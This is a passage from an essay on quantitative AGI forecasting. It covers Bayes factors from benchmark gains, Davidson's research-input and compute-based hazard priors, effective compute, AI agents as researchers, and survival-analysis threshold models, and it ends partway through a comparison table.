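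How much a benchmark gain should change a forecast also depends on when the forecast was made. In 2021, Steinhardt commissioned predictions from the forecasting company Hypermind, whose forecasters expected a MATH score of 12.7% by June 2022. The actual score was 50.3%. Steinhardt then made his own predictions for June 2023. The score had risen to 69.6% by then, another large gain, but this was slightly below the middle of his predicted range, so someone who had already updated on the 2022 result had little reason to update again.

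The same goes for the IMO. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that that year's gold medals revealed little about progress. Five of the six problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, and the sixth was so hard that none of the systems solved it. In May, Google's Deep Think had solved a problem from that year's American olympiad that was harder than any of those five. The article does credit the new systems with reliability, since they had only one attempt at each problem and made no logical errors on the five. This view is consistent with the 2.3% in the table. Most of the surprise had come in stages between 2022 and 2025, and a forecaster who had updated at each stage shouldn't count it again when the medal came.

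Fast progress sometimes provides almost no information about AGI timelines, as forecasts for 2025 show. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the best score was 2% when the survey opened and 24% shortly afterwards. The median forecast for the end of the year was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Respondents who expected such machines by 2030 predicted the year's results about as well as those who expected them later, so the results do little to show which group is right.

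Fast progress can count against AGI being near if a forecaster expected even faster progress. The Redwood Research forecaster had expected somewhat more from 2025. On METR's measure, task length doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with a historical average of about 210, but the forecaster still cut the probability of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, a Bayes factor of about a half. The forecaster's next update was upward. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reported that AI systems could do more on very large programming tasks than expected, and predicted faster progress in 2026 than in 2025.

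### Errors in both directions

Forecasters have not consistently underestimated AI progress, so one cannot simply correct their probabilities upwards. In *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* (2021), an early analysis of predictions on the forecasting website Metaculus, Charles Dillon found weak and inconclusive evidence that people had expected more AI progress than occurred. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023), Javier Prieto looked at 69 resolved questions from a tournament with cash prizes. He found that forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power and the number of research papers, with no bias over all the questions together.

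Forecasters in the 2025 survey overestimated the score on one benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real programming problems. They expected 88%, and the result was 80.9%. They underestimated the score on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, where they expected 62% and the result was 82%. They also expected the combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. The superforecasters and experts who had underestimated AI in 2022 were too optimistic about green technology. The superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

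A forecaster has some reason to raise older predictions of benchmark scores, but not to assume that every AI development will come sooner than predicted. Even for benchmarks, the correction may be out of date. Prieto was about 80% confident that Metaculus had underestimated benchmark progress, but he expected forecasters to have learned from the error.

Recorded probabilities are only moderately informative. In Metaculus's own review of 64 yes-or-no questions about AI, the community's average squared error was 0.207, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat an algorithm that extended the current trend, partly because many questions were about things that change slowly. A trend line drawn before the result may therefore be as good a source for the second number as a person's forecast.

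### From a benchmark to AGI

As with the Go win in 2016, a surprising score may show only that someone's model of the benchmark was wrong. Recorded forecasts of the score don't show whether that score was more likely if AGI is near than if it is far off. In *Personal forecasting retrospective* (2022), Eli Lifland, a forecaster who badly underestimated progress on the MATH benchmark, wrote that he was confused about how to update his AGI forecast in response. He was making "some intuitive adjustment based on 'surprisingness'" without a clear model of which abilities AI systems still lacked.

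A benchmark gain is weaker evidence that AGI is near when a narrow trick could also have produced it. Suppose a system can beat a benchmark through either a general advance in reasoning or a trick that works only on that benchmark. The advance has a 20% chance of occurring this year if AGI is near and 2% if it is far, while the trick has an independent 8% chance in either case. The benchmark then has a 26.4% chance of being beaten this year if AGI is near and 9.8% if it is far, which gives a Bayes factor of 2.7. Without the trick, the factor would be 10. A forecaster who later learns which route the system took can revise the factor to 10 for the general advance or to roughly 1 for the trick.

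In a comment on a 2022 bet about the IMO, a former jury member of a related competition pointed out that in some years a program with special-purpose solvers for geometry and certain equations could come close to full marks without being able to make progress on the hardest problem. The systems that won gold in 2025 were language models, which makes it much less plausible that their scores came from such narrow methods.

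The bet was between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers who had long disagreed about how AI would develop. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of winning gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano said in advance that a gold would raise his chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%. That takes the odds from 1:3 to 2:3, a Bayes factor of 2. Combined with his 8%, these figures imply that he thought gold about 12.8% likely if transformative AI was coming by 2040 and 6.4% likely if it wasn't. The result was a big surprise but only moderate evidence, because he hadn't expected it in either case. A factor of 2 takes the baseline from 2.6% to 5.1%.

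Christiano also suggested at first that someone who had trusted the two men equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much after a gold. A commenter called this far too strong, given how little time either man had spent on the question, and proposed a factor of about 1.05. Christiano largely agreed, replying that the bet compared a few hours of thought by each man, while people wanted to know whose model of AI was right.

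Lifland had a similar exchange with a reader, who argued that since the forecasts had all underestimated progress, human-level AI should also come sooner than expected. Lifland didn't want to update much on a few data points, and cited Dillon's finding that Metaculus forecasters had, if anything, overestimated progress. He thought MATH and MMLU were more relevant than the average Metaculus question, but not by enough to outweigh that finding. He made a moderate update himself, raising his probability of transformative AI by 2036 from a little over 10% to about 20%. That is a Bayes factor of at most 2.25, and he attributed part of the change to other arguments. His median date for an AI winning IMO gold moved much further, from 2047 to 2033.

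Prieto's later analysis weakens Lifland's use of Dillon, because it found that forecasters had been too pessimistic about benchmarks in particular. But that isn't enough to support the reader's argument, because a habit of underestimating test scores carries over to AGI dates only if people derive those dates from test scores, and many don't. As Epoch AI points out, some people have long timelines because they doubt that benchmarks measure progress towards AGI, not because they expect scores to rise slowly. They would expect high scores even if AGI were far off, so for them the Bayes factor is close to 1. The 2022 tournament does little to show which camp is right, since participants' accuracy on short-run questions had no clear relation to their views on long-run risks.

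A much larger surprise came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which computers can check every step. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* includes a table of older expert forecasts, in which the median date for AI proving theorems fit for the top mathematics journals was 2066.

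More recent forecasts exist, but they fit the event poorly. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) covers a list of prize problems that includes the Riemann hypothesis. Before the proof, the median forecast was December 2035, with a 26.5% chance of a solution before 2030, so the chance for 2026 alone must have been smaller. However, only 17 people had made forecasts, and the question requires an AI that works independently and a proof published in a journal. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel more broadly whether AI would solve one of these problems or "substantially assist" in solving it, a question discussed in *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. A forecaster who wants the second number has to match the wording to what happened.

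Yudkowsky supplied the assumption that ties the proof to AGI. In a comment quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argued that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything that can be tested definitively, including improving AI. He added that one could dismiss earlier results by supposing that the famous problems AI had solved happened to be easy for it. That reply doesn't work for the Riemann hypothesis, because people had named it in advance as a warning sign.

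Naming it in advance does remove much of the worry about selection. The claim that the methods will generalise concerns the first probability, and it is strongest for work that a computer can check as strictly as a Lean proof. AGI by Davidson's definition also has to do the many cognitive tasks that nobody can check that way. A forecaster should use a large Bayes factor if they think automated AI research would soon solve those tasks too, and a much smaller one if they think the tasks will remain hard.

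### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a language model's loss from the resources used to train it. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text. A common form is

L(C) = L₀ + A × C⁻ᵃ,

where C is the amount of computation, L₀ is the loss that no amount of computation removes, and A and a are constants. Take a = 0.05 for illustration, and let computation grow fourfold each year. In ten years it grows about a millionfold, and the removable part of the loss falls by half.

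A formula like this is good evidence that more inputs produce more progress. However, AGI depends on which tasks software can do, and the formula doesn't give the loss at which software could do them all. On these numbers, AGI is a little over seven years away if it requires the removable loss to fall to 60% of its present level, and 13 years away if it requires a fall to 40%. Both hypotheses predict the same losses until AGI arrives, so each new training run that lands on the curve gives a Bayes factor of 1 between them.

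Even predicting a test score from scaling takes extra judgment. Steinhardt correctly predicted that most of the gain on MMLU by 2023 would come from scaling up, though he slightly underestimated how much it would help. In his MATH forecast, he forgot that future models would train on more data as well as being bigger.

A scaling law that continues to hold is evidence against the possibility that scaling will stop working. Suppose a forecaster starts from the baseline 2.6% chance of AGI by 2036, thinks there is a 30% chance that scaling will stop working, and believes AGI could not arrive by 2036 if it does. Learning for certain that scaling will continue to work would raise the forecaster's chance of AGI by 2036 from 2.6% to 3.8%. The increase is small because the forecaster already expected scaling to continue, whereas learning that it will stop would cut the chance to zero.

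### Ten gains or one

A forecaster who has settled on a Bayes factor for one benchmark still has to combine it with the factors for the others. Suppose ten benchmarks show large gains in a year, each with a Bayes factor of 2. If the gains are independent both when AGI is near and when it is far, the factors multiply to 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which raises the baseline's 2.6% to 96.5%.

Now suppose a single advance in general ability drives all ten gains. The advance has an 80% chance of occurring if AGI is near and a 40% chance if AGI is far, and the ten scores rise if and only if it occurs. Each gain on its own still has a Bayes factor of 2. But once one score has risen, the other nine are certain to rise too, so they add no further evidence. The combined Bayes factor is therefore 2, and the forecast is 5.1%.

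Real benchmarks lie between these cases, probably nearer the second. Epoch AI notes that scores on FrontierMath and on OSWorld, a test of computer use, correlate strongly with scores on three benchmarks of programming and cybersecurity, perhaps because they all reflect one underlying capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale, relies on such correlations.

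Additional benchmarks help rule out narrow tricks. In the earlier example, one benchmark had a Bayes factor of 2.7 because a trick might have solved it. If a second benchmark would be solved by the same general advance but would need a separate trick, the two together have a factor of 7.8. With ten such benchmarks the factor reaches 10, which is how many times as likely the general advance is under one hypothesis as under the other, and further benchmarks can't raise it. Multiplying ten factors of 2.7 together would wrongly give about 20,000.

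Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, recalls that on October 6, 2026, OpenAI announced 722 manuscripts, each solving a well-known open problem. The range of problems makes it very unlikely that the models relied on a narrow trick. But all 722 solutions came from one company in a single announcement, and most of what they show about AGI is that the company's models had become very good at mathematics. A forecaster who gave each solution a Bayes factor of just 1.1 and multiplied them as if they were independent would get a total of about 10³⁰, which greatly overstates the evidence.

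In *The Advent of Technological Singularity*, Lara, Lizcano and colleagues (2019) tried to replace mere opinions about AGI with a "formal metric" based on Bayes' theorem. They took seven achievements, including Deep Blue's win at chess and Watson's at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and judged how each bore on nine aspects of intelligence, such as learning and creativity. They put the probability that AGI will be achieved at 83%.

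Judging by their figures, Lara and colleagues multiplied the odds by a factor for each piece of evidence, as if the pieces were independent. For learning, the odds rise from 1:1 to 9:1 after a program that taught itself an Atari game, to 51:1 after the Go program AlphaGo, and to 969:1 after its successor AlphaZero, a probability of 99.9%. All three programs came from the same company, DeepMind, and learned with related methods. Lara and colleagues considered whether to count AlphaGo and AlphaZero separately and decided to. If one underlying advance explains all three programs, and the forecaster keeps only the largest of the three factors, the odds are 19:1 and the probability is 95%.

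A more basic fault is that the calculation in effect takes the probability of each achievement if AGI is coming and subtracts it from 1 to get the probability if AGI is not. The factors for learning, for example, are 9, 5.67 and 19, which are the odds for probabilities of 90%, 85% and 95%, and the factors for the other aspects follow the same pattern. The two probabilities need not add up to 1, because they assume different hypotheses. AlphaZero might have been 95% likely in both cases, and its Bayes factor would then be 1. The final 83% is an average over the nine aspects, two of which remain at 50% because none of the achievements were relevant to them. It is also the probability that AGI will ever come, so it could not update the baseline's forecast for 2027–2036 even if the factors were right.

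## Hazard rates that rise with research inputs

The baseline counts 1960 and 2026 as one trial each, although AI research now uses far more people and computers. The smallest change that accounts for this growth keeps the chance of success per trial constant but increases the number of trials each year. The chance of AGI in a given year can then rise, even though each failure still lowers the estimated chance per trial.

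### The hazard formula

Research effort can be measured in units such as a year's work by one researcher. Let g(t) be the effort per year at time t, and G(t) the total since the start-time. If each unit has the same small, unknown chance λ of producing AGI, the probability that a total effort of G hasn't produced it is e^(−λG).

The natural prior for λ is the gamma distribution, the continuous counterpart of Davidson's beta distribution. Its height at λ is proportional to λ^(α−1) × e^(−βλ), where α is again the number of virtual successes and β is the prior's scale in units of effort. Multiplying this by e^(−λG) gives the same curve with β + G in place of β. The average value of λ was α/β and is now α/(β + G). Multiplying that by the effort per year gives the hazard rate:

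h(t) = α × g(t) / (β + G(t)).

Setting α = 1, β = 299 and one unit of effort a year reproduces the baseline. After 70 years the hazard is 1/369, or 0.27%. The chance of no AGI while total effort grows from G to G′ is ((β + G)/(β + G′))^α. For the next ten years that is 369/379, so the chance of AGI is again 2.6%.

More effort raises the numerator immediately but the denominator only gradually, so the hazard rises whenever yearly effort grows at a percentage rate above h/α. At the baseline's present hazard, the number of trials per year would need to grow by just over 0.27% annually.

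### If every unit of effort is a trial

Suppose effort starts at one unit a year and grows exponentially at rate r. After t years, yearly effort is g = e^(rt) and total effort so far is G = (e^(rt) − 1)/r. Once G is much larger than β, g is about r × G and the denominator, β + G, is about G, so the hazard is close to α × r, or 11% a year with 11% growth and one virtual success. If β is larger than 1/r, about nine units here, the hazard keeps rising towards this limit for as long as AGI fails to arrive, because yearly effort grows faster than the estimated chance per unit falls.

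The forecast then depends heavily on β. If β stays at 299 units, the chance of AGI in 2027–2036 is 66%, but the same prior gave only a 1.5% chance of reaching the end of 2026 without AGI. Choosing β to give a 25% chance of AGI in the first hundred years, as in the baseline, lowers the chance for 2027–2036 to 2.4%. But the cumulative probability then rises from 25% in 2056 to 75% in 2076.

Davidson rejects this way of counting because that window is so narrow. He thinks our uncertainty about the effort AGI needs spans many orders of magnitude, but this prior puts most of its probability within one or two. With one virtual success, half of the probability always lies between β/3 and 3β units of effort, a ninefold range that the field crosses in 20 years at 11% growth. Counting every unit as a trial therefore implies that we know roughly how much work AGI takes, or at least that we know it far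 better than the rest of the framework assumes.

### Counting percentage increases

Davidson's alternative is to define a trial as a 1% rise in the total number of researcher-years so far. He gets this from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L × A^φ.

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent φ determines how past progress affects present research. If it is positive, earlier discoveries make researchers more productive, and if it is negative, new ideas get harder to find. Jones argued that φ must be below 1. If it were 1, the growth rate of technology would have risen with the number of researchers during the twentieth century, but it stayed roughly constant.

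To find the effect of cumulative research, divide both sides by A^φ and integrate over time. If R is the total number of researcher-years, and one ignores a constant for the initial level of technology, this gives

A^(1−φ)/(1 − φ) = δ × R.

So A is proportional to R^(1/(1 − φ)), and a 1% rise in R raises A by about 1/(1 − φ) percent. That is 2% if φ is 0.5, and 0.5% if φ is −1. Davidson then assumes that each 1% rise in A has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, so the chance per 1% rise in R is also constant.

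The forecast depends mostly on this assumption. Assuming instead that each absolute increase in A has the same chance of producing AGI would favour later years much more strongly. Davidson prefers percentages partly because he thinks successive 1% improvements involve similar amounts of qualitative progress. Epoch AI adds that the definition doesn't make AGI certain in the first researcher-year, even though any effort is then an infinite percentage increase on zero, because AI research started from a technological level above zero.

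Defining a trial as a percentage increase in total research also removes most of the rise in the hazard. If the number of researchers grows at a steady rate, total research eventually grows at that rate too, and every year contains the same number of trials. The hazard then drifts slowly downwards, as it does when trials are calendar years, and rises only if growth speeds up.

Davidson still gets a higher forecast this way, because AI research has grown faster than research in general. He sets the first-trial probability so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014, gets the same forecast as it would if each trial were a calendar year. For AI he uses 11%, based on the growth in published papers, though estimates in his sources range from 3% to 21%. At 11% growth, each year contains about two and a half times as many trials as at 4.3%. This raises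 his central estimate for AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 7.9%. If he uses 8.6% as the normal growth rate instead of 4.3%, the estimate is only 5.1%.

The same adjustment raises the baseline for 2027–2036 from 2.6% to 5.0%. Increasing the adjustment further has less and less effect, because it adds failed trials to past years as well as trials to future years. If every past year since 1956 and every future year contained k trials, the ten-year chance would be 10k/(299 + 80k), which stays below 12.5% however large k is. That limit is the figure from the continuous version of Laplace's rule. With one virtual success and failures counted from 1956, a forecast can exceed 12.5% only if future years contain more trials than past years did.

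### Computing power as the input

Davidson's other definition of a trial is a 1% rise in the largest amount of computation used to develop an AI system. The growth equation is the same, except that the increase in computation replaces the number of researchers.

| One trial | Low | Central | High | High, with a late start-time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% rise in researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
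| 1% rise in largest computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

These are Davidson's estimates for AGI by 2036, made at the end of 2020. Computation gives the highest because its price had been falling quickly and spending on it was rising. The central estimate of 15% also relies on giving half the weight to a recent start-time, which discards most of the failed trials. Without the recent start-time, the estimate is 12%. Halving the number of virtual successes lowers it further, to 9.2%, and lowers the researcher-year estimate to 5.8%. These choices matter more than they did for calendar years because AGI's absence is more surprising when the record contains more trials.

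To set a first-trial probability for computation, Davidson asks how many doublings of computation are worth one doubling of researcher-years. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given score on ImageNet, a test of image recognition, by a factor of 44 in seven years. That is about five and a half doublings, while total researcher-years roughly doubled. A ratio of five gives a 7% chance of AGI by 2036 if the largest training run costs $100 million by then, and 13% if it costs $100 billion. A ratio of one gives 13% and 22%, and even starting from a first-trial probability of 1/3000, it gives 8.1% in the $100 billion case.

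The rest of his estimate uses compute anchors, which are biological quantities that might indicate how much computation AGI needs. A colleague's median estimate was that matching the human brain takes about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a person's learning over that time takes about 10²⁴ operations. Another colleague estimated that all the nervous systems in the history of evolution performed about 10⁴¹ operations.

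For the lifetime anchor, Davidson assumes a 50% chance that AGI will have arrived by the time developers use 10²⁴ operations on one system, and counts failures from 1956. For the evolution anchor, he assumes a 50% chance by 10⁴¹ and counts failures only from 10²¹ operations, enough to run a brain-sized program for two weeks. He reasons that the first AGI will probably need at least as much computation as a brain, and that developers will have to run it for about two weeks to remove its faults. He doesn't literally believe any of these hypotheses but considers them useful reference points.

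His last method is a log-uniform distribution, which gives every tenfold increase between a start-point and an end-point the same probability. From 10²¹ to 10⁴¹ there are 20 tenfold increases, so if AGI must arrive somewhere in that range, each has a 5% chance beforehand. If the first ten pass without AGI, the remaining ten share all the probability, and the next one has a 10% chance. If only one is left, its chance is 100%. Because the forecaster assumes AGI must arrive by the end-point, each tenfold increase without AGI raises the chance for the next one, which cannot happen under any constant-hazard prior.

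| Method | Largest run costs $100 million in 2036 | Largest run costs $100 billion in 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion from researcher-years | 7% | 13% |
| Lifetime anchor | 8.9% | 16% |
| Evolution anchor | 13% | 22% |
| Log-uniform | 15% | 29% |

If AGI had to arrive by 10⁴¹ operations, the log-uniform method would give 19% in the cheaper case. Davidson's 15% is equivalent to reserving about a fifth of the probability for AGI needing more operations than that. His central estimate for computation, also 15%, is the average of all eight figures in the table. Only the two methods with the highest figures ignore failures below 10²¹ operations.

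### Better algorithms

Measuring only physical computation leaves out improvements in how developers use it. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in what AI models can do. Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, wrote that people tend to overestimate the computation used to train its models, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026). Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each to train.

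One can include algorithmic progress by counting effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the gain in efficiency. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that gain at about sixfold a year. For illustration, suppose the largest training run grew from 3 × 10²³ operations in 2020, Davidson's figure for OpenAI's GPT-3, to 10²⁶ in 2026. Physical computation then grew about 2.6-fold a year, which is 97 trials if each trial is a 1% increase. A sixfold gain in efficiency adds 180, for a total of 277 trials a year.

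If both trends since 2020 continue to 2036, the baseline's first-trial probability and Davidson's ratio of five give an 8.1% chance of AGI in 2027–2036 using physical computation alone, and 18.7% using effective compute. The second figure excludes algorithmic progress before 2020. If algorithms had improved at the ImageNet rate since 1956, the extra failures would lower it to about 15%.

The sixfold figure is uncertain. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the published methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy tests. They found a 12-fold gain in efficiency from better data and a 3.7-fold gain from better models. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year, which gives an effective-compute forecast of 12.4%. Their largest runs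 used only 10¹⁹ operations and covered only pretraining, the first stage of training, so they may have missed much of the progress at leading companies. Using this estimate instead of the sixfold one changes the forecast by about six percentage points.

McCandlish's correction to outside estimates also affects the forecast from physical computation alone, which falls from 8.1% to 5.2% if the largest run in 2026 took 10²⁵ operations instead of 10²⁶. But the correction doesn't change how good the models are, so their developers must have used computation more efficiently than outsiders thought. An error in the estimate of physical computation therefore largely cancels out in effective compute.

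It cancels because people measure efficiency from results, as the reduction in computation needed to achieve the same score. A forecaster who counts efficiency gains as trials has therefore already begun to tie the hazard to what AI systems can do. Changing the unit could also raise the forecast without any new evidence. Most technologies improve partly through better methods, and the cases behind the 1/300 first-trial probability presumably did too. Algorithmic progress is therefore a reason to raise the forecast only if it is faster than normal, just as growth in the number of researchers was a reason only if it exceeded 4.3%.

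### AI systems as researchers

In the growth equation, L is a number of people, but AI systems now do some of the research. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reported that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, where an agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own. If an agent-workday counts as much as a human workday, OpenAI's research labour was 4.1 times that of its human staff alone.

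The table shows what this would do to the researcher-year forecast if the whole field used agents as heavily from 2027 on.

| Research effort in 2027–2036 | Chance of AGI |
|---|---|
| Human researchers only, growing 11% a year | 5.0% |
| Labour 4.1 times as large, with progress per year proportional to its square root | 7.2% |
| Labour 4.1 times as large, counted fully | 9.7% |
| As above, with agent-workdays per human workday doubling every year | 25% |

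A single jump in labour raises the hazard only temporarily. In the third row, the chance of AGI in 2027 is 1.8%, compared with 0.5% for human researchers alone. By 2036 the yearly chance falls to 0.7%, because the same yearly effort is a smaller percentage of the accumulated total. The hazard stays up only if agents keep multiplying. In the last row, the yearly chance rises to about 3.2% in 2032 before it starts to fall.

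There are good reasons not to count agents fully. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the 3.1 figure measures running time, converted into eight-hour days and added up over agents that work in parallel. It is therefore weak evidence of how much research they finish. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help in October, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code to serve models.

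Research also needs computation for experiments, which Kaplan calls "perhaps the most important resource". If the number of agents grows but computation doesn't, many agents will be waiting for results. The square root in the second row is a crude way to allow for this. OpenAI had warned in September that AI research has many potential bottlenecks, so overall progress would probably not keep pace with its measures of agent use.

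A more direct approach is to measure how much faster research has become. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. The team was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the benchmark analysis, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so others can't easily check the conclusion.

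In the growth equation, doubling the number of 1% trials per year doubles the rate at which technology improves. If the entire field sustained twice the earlier pace until 2036, the researcher-year forecast would be 9.5%. At 1.4 times the earlier pace it would be 6.8%, and METR's range gives forecasts from 5.5% to 13%.

Another company might find no speed-up, even if AI wrote most of its code. In Jones's model, steady growth requires more and more research labour, and AI agents might have supplied some of the increase that the company needed just to keep its pace. If so, they would belong in the count of research labour, and the lack of a speed-up would not by itself justify leaving the forecast at 5.0%.

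Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their AI research is done by AI and how they allocate their computation. Forecasters could then use a figure for the field instead of assuming that every company resembles OpenAI, but they would still not know how much an hour of an agent's work is worth.

### Effort without success

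The main objection to all of these methods is that inputs measure effort, and people can try hard for decades without getting closer to AGI. A forecaster who counts researcher-years or physical computation would give AGI by 2036 the same probability even if the same inputs had produced AI systems in 2026 no better than those of 1990.

More research effort can even lower the forecast later. Suppose agents quadruple the field's research labour and AGI still hasn't arrived by the end of 2036. More trials have then failed than if people had worked alone, so the estimated chance per trial is lower. That is reasonable if the extra effort achieved nothing, but much less reasonable if the agents have by then taken over most intellectual work and lack only a few of the abilities AGI requires.

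A field's growth is also a sign of progress. Davidson notes that investment will presumably be correlated with what AI systems can do, and that a $100 billion training run is plausible only if earlier spending has produced promising and profitable results. His trials are based on the researchers and computers that the money pays for, and leave out the evidence that investors thought the money worth spending.

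A likelihood term can add that inference. If growth on the present scale is three times as probable when AGI is less than ten years away as when it isn't, the researcher-year forecast rises from 5.0% to 13.6%. The factor of three is only an example, and it should be closer to 1 if investors would have spent as much on useful software that was never going to lead to AGI. Investors see the same test results and products as everyone else, so a forecaster who has already updated on those should give investors' spending much less weight.

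## Hazard rates tied to measured capability

The hazard rate can depend on what AI systems can do instead of on effort. Research that achieves nothing then doesn't raise the forecast, however many people and computers it uses. The methods come from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long events take to happen, such as a patient's death or a machine's breakdown.

### Hazards that grow with a score

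The standard tool of survival analysis is the proportional-hazards model, which the statistician David Cox introduced in 1972. If a patient's score at time t is x(t), the hazard rate is

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b × x(t)).

The base hazard h₀ is the same for everyone. Each extra point on the score multiplies the hazard by exp(b), whatever the starting score.

For AGI, x could be the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score on it has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. Suppose the score keeps rising at that pace and today's hazard is the baseline's 0.27% a year.

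| Value of b | Growth in the hazard per year | Chance of AGI in 2027–2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 2.7% |
| 0.02 | 1.3-fold | 14% |
| 0.05 | 2-fold | 98.5% |

The forecast depends almost entirely on b, and nothing in the history of AI provides an estimate of it. Cox's method estimates b from deaths. Each death contributes a factor

exp(b × xᵢ) / Σ exp(b × xⱼ),

where xᵢ is the score of the person who died and the sum runs over everyone who was still alive just before. If the people who die tend to have higher scores than the people who don't, b is positive. AGI has never arrived, so there are no such factors. Even its arrival wouldn't help, because there is only one field of AI. The sum would have a single term, and the factor would equal 1 for every value of b.

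A forecaster could fix the base hazard and look for the b that makes AGI's absence so far most probable. If today's hazard is fixed at 0.27%, the chance of no AGI in the past two years was 99.5% with b = 0 and 99.7% with b = 0.05, because a larger b implies a lower hazard in the past. The Bayes factor in favour of b = 0.05 is therefore only 1.0025, although it gives a forecast of 98.5% and b = 0 gives 2.7%. If the forecaster instead fixes the hazard of two years ago at 0.27%, AGI's absence slightly favours the smaller b.

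Medical statisticians often work with a marker that doctors measure repeatedly, such as the number of immune cells in the blood of people with HIV. The readings are noisy, and they stop when the patient dies. A joint model handles both problems by fitting two linked equations at once, one for the marker's underlying path and one for a hazard that depends on that path instead of on the latest reading. Treating noisy readings as exact usually makes b look smaller than it is.

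A joint model would suit the capability side of the AGI problem well because capability scores are uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which is almost half a year of progress. Hundreds of AI models have been scored, enough to estimate the path of x and project it with error bars that reflect the uncertainty. But a joint model estimates b, the link between score and hazard, from the patients who have died. No arrival of AGI has been observed, so b would still be a guess.

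### An unknown threshold

The guess is easier to examine in another form. Suppose AGI arrives when x reaches a certain level, the threshold, and nobody knows where that is. Let F(x) be the probability that the threshold is at or below x, and f(x) the corresponding density, the probability per point near x. If x only ever rises, AGI is still absent at time t exactly when the threshold is above x(t), so

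P(no AGI by t) = 1 − F(x(t)).

During a short time dt, capability rises by (dx/dt) × dt. The chance that the threshold lies in that small stretch is f(x) × (dx/dt) × dt. Dividing by the probability that AGI hasn't arrived yet, and by dt, gives the hazard rate:

h(t) = (dx/dt) × f(x) / (1 − F(x)).

The hazard is the speed of progress multiplied by the chance per point that the threshold comes next, given that it is still ahead.

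When capability rises at a steady speed, every proportional-hazards model with a positive b is equivalent to a threshold model whose threshold follows a Gompertz distribution, which actuaries use for human lifespans. In the example with b = 0.05, half of the distribution's probability lies between 86 and 118 points above today's level. A forecaster who chose 0.05 because it looked small would therefore be claiming to know the level at which AGI arrives to within about two years of progress.

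The constant-hazard prior is also a threshold model. Let x be the number of years since 1956, which rises by one a year, and let

1 − F(x) = 299/(299 + x).

The density at x years is 299/(299 + x)², so the hazard is 1/(299 + x). After 70 years that is 1/369, the same as in the baseline, and the chance of AGI in the next ten years is again 2.6%. This version assumes that AGI takes a fixed but unknown number of years, with no trials that succeed or fail by luck. Davidson, who regards the trials as optional, notes that every prior in his framework is equivalent to a distribution of this kind over the total input that AGI requires. The baseline's distribution has a very long tail, with half its probability beyond 299 years and a quarter beyond 897.

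In a threshold model, if AGI has not arrived, the threshold must be above the present capability level, so the forecaster rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. How this affects the hazard rate depends on the shape of the distribution. The table compares three shapes for the gap between today's level and the threshold, assuming measured capability, x, rises by 14 points a year.

| Distribution of the gap | Hazard rate now, per year | Chance of AGI in ten years | Chance in the following ten years, if it hasn't arrived |
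|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, mean of 150 points | 0.093 | 61% | 61% |
| Long-tailed, median of 150 points | 0.093 | 48% | 33% |
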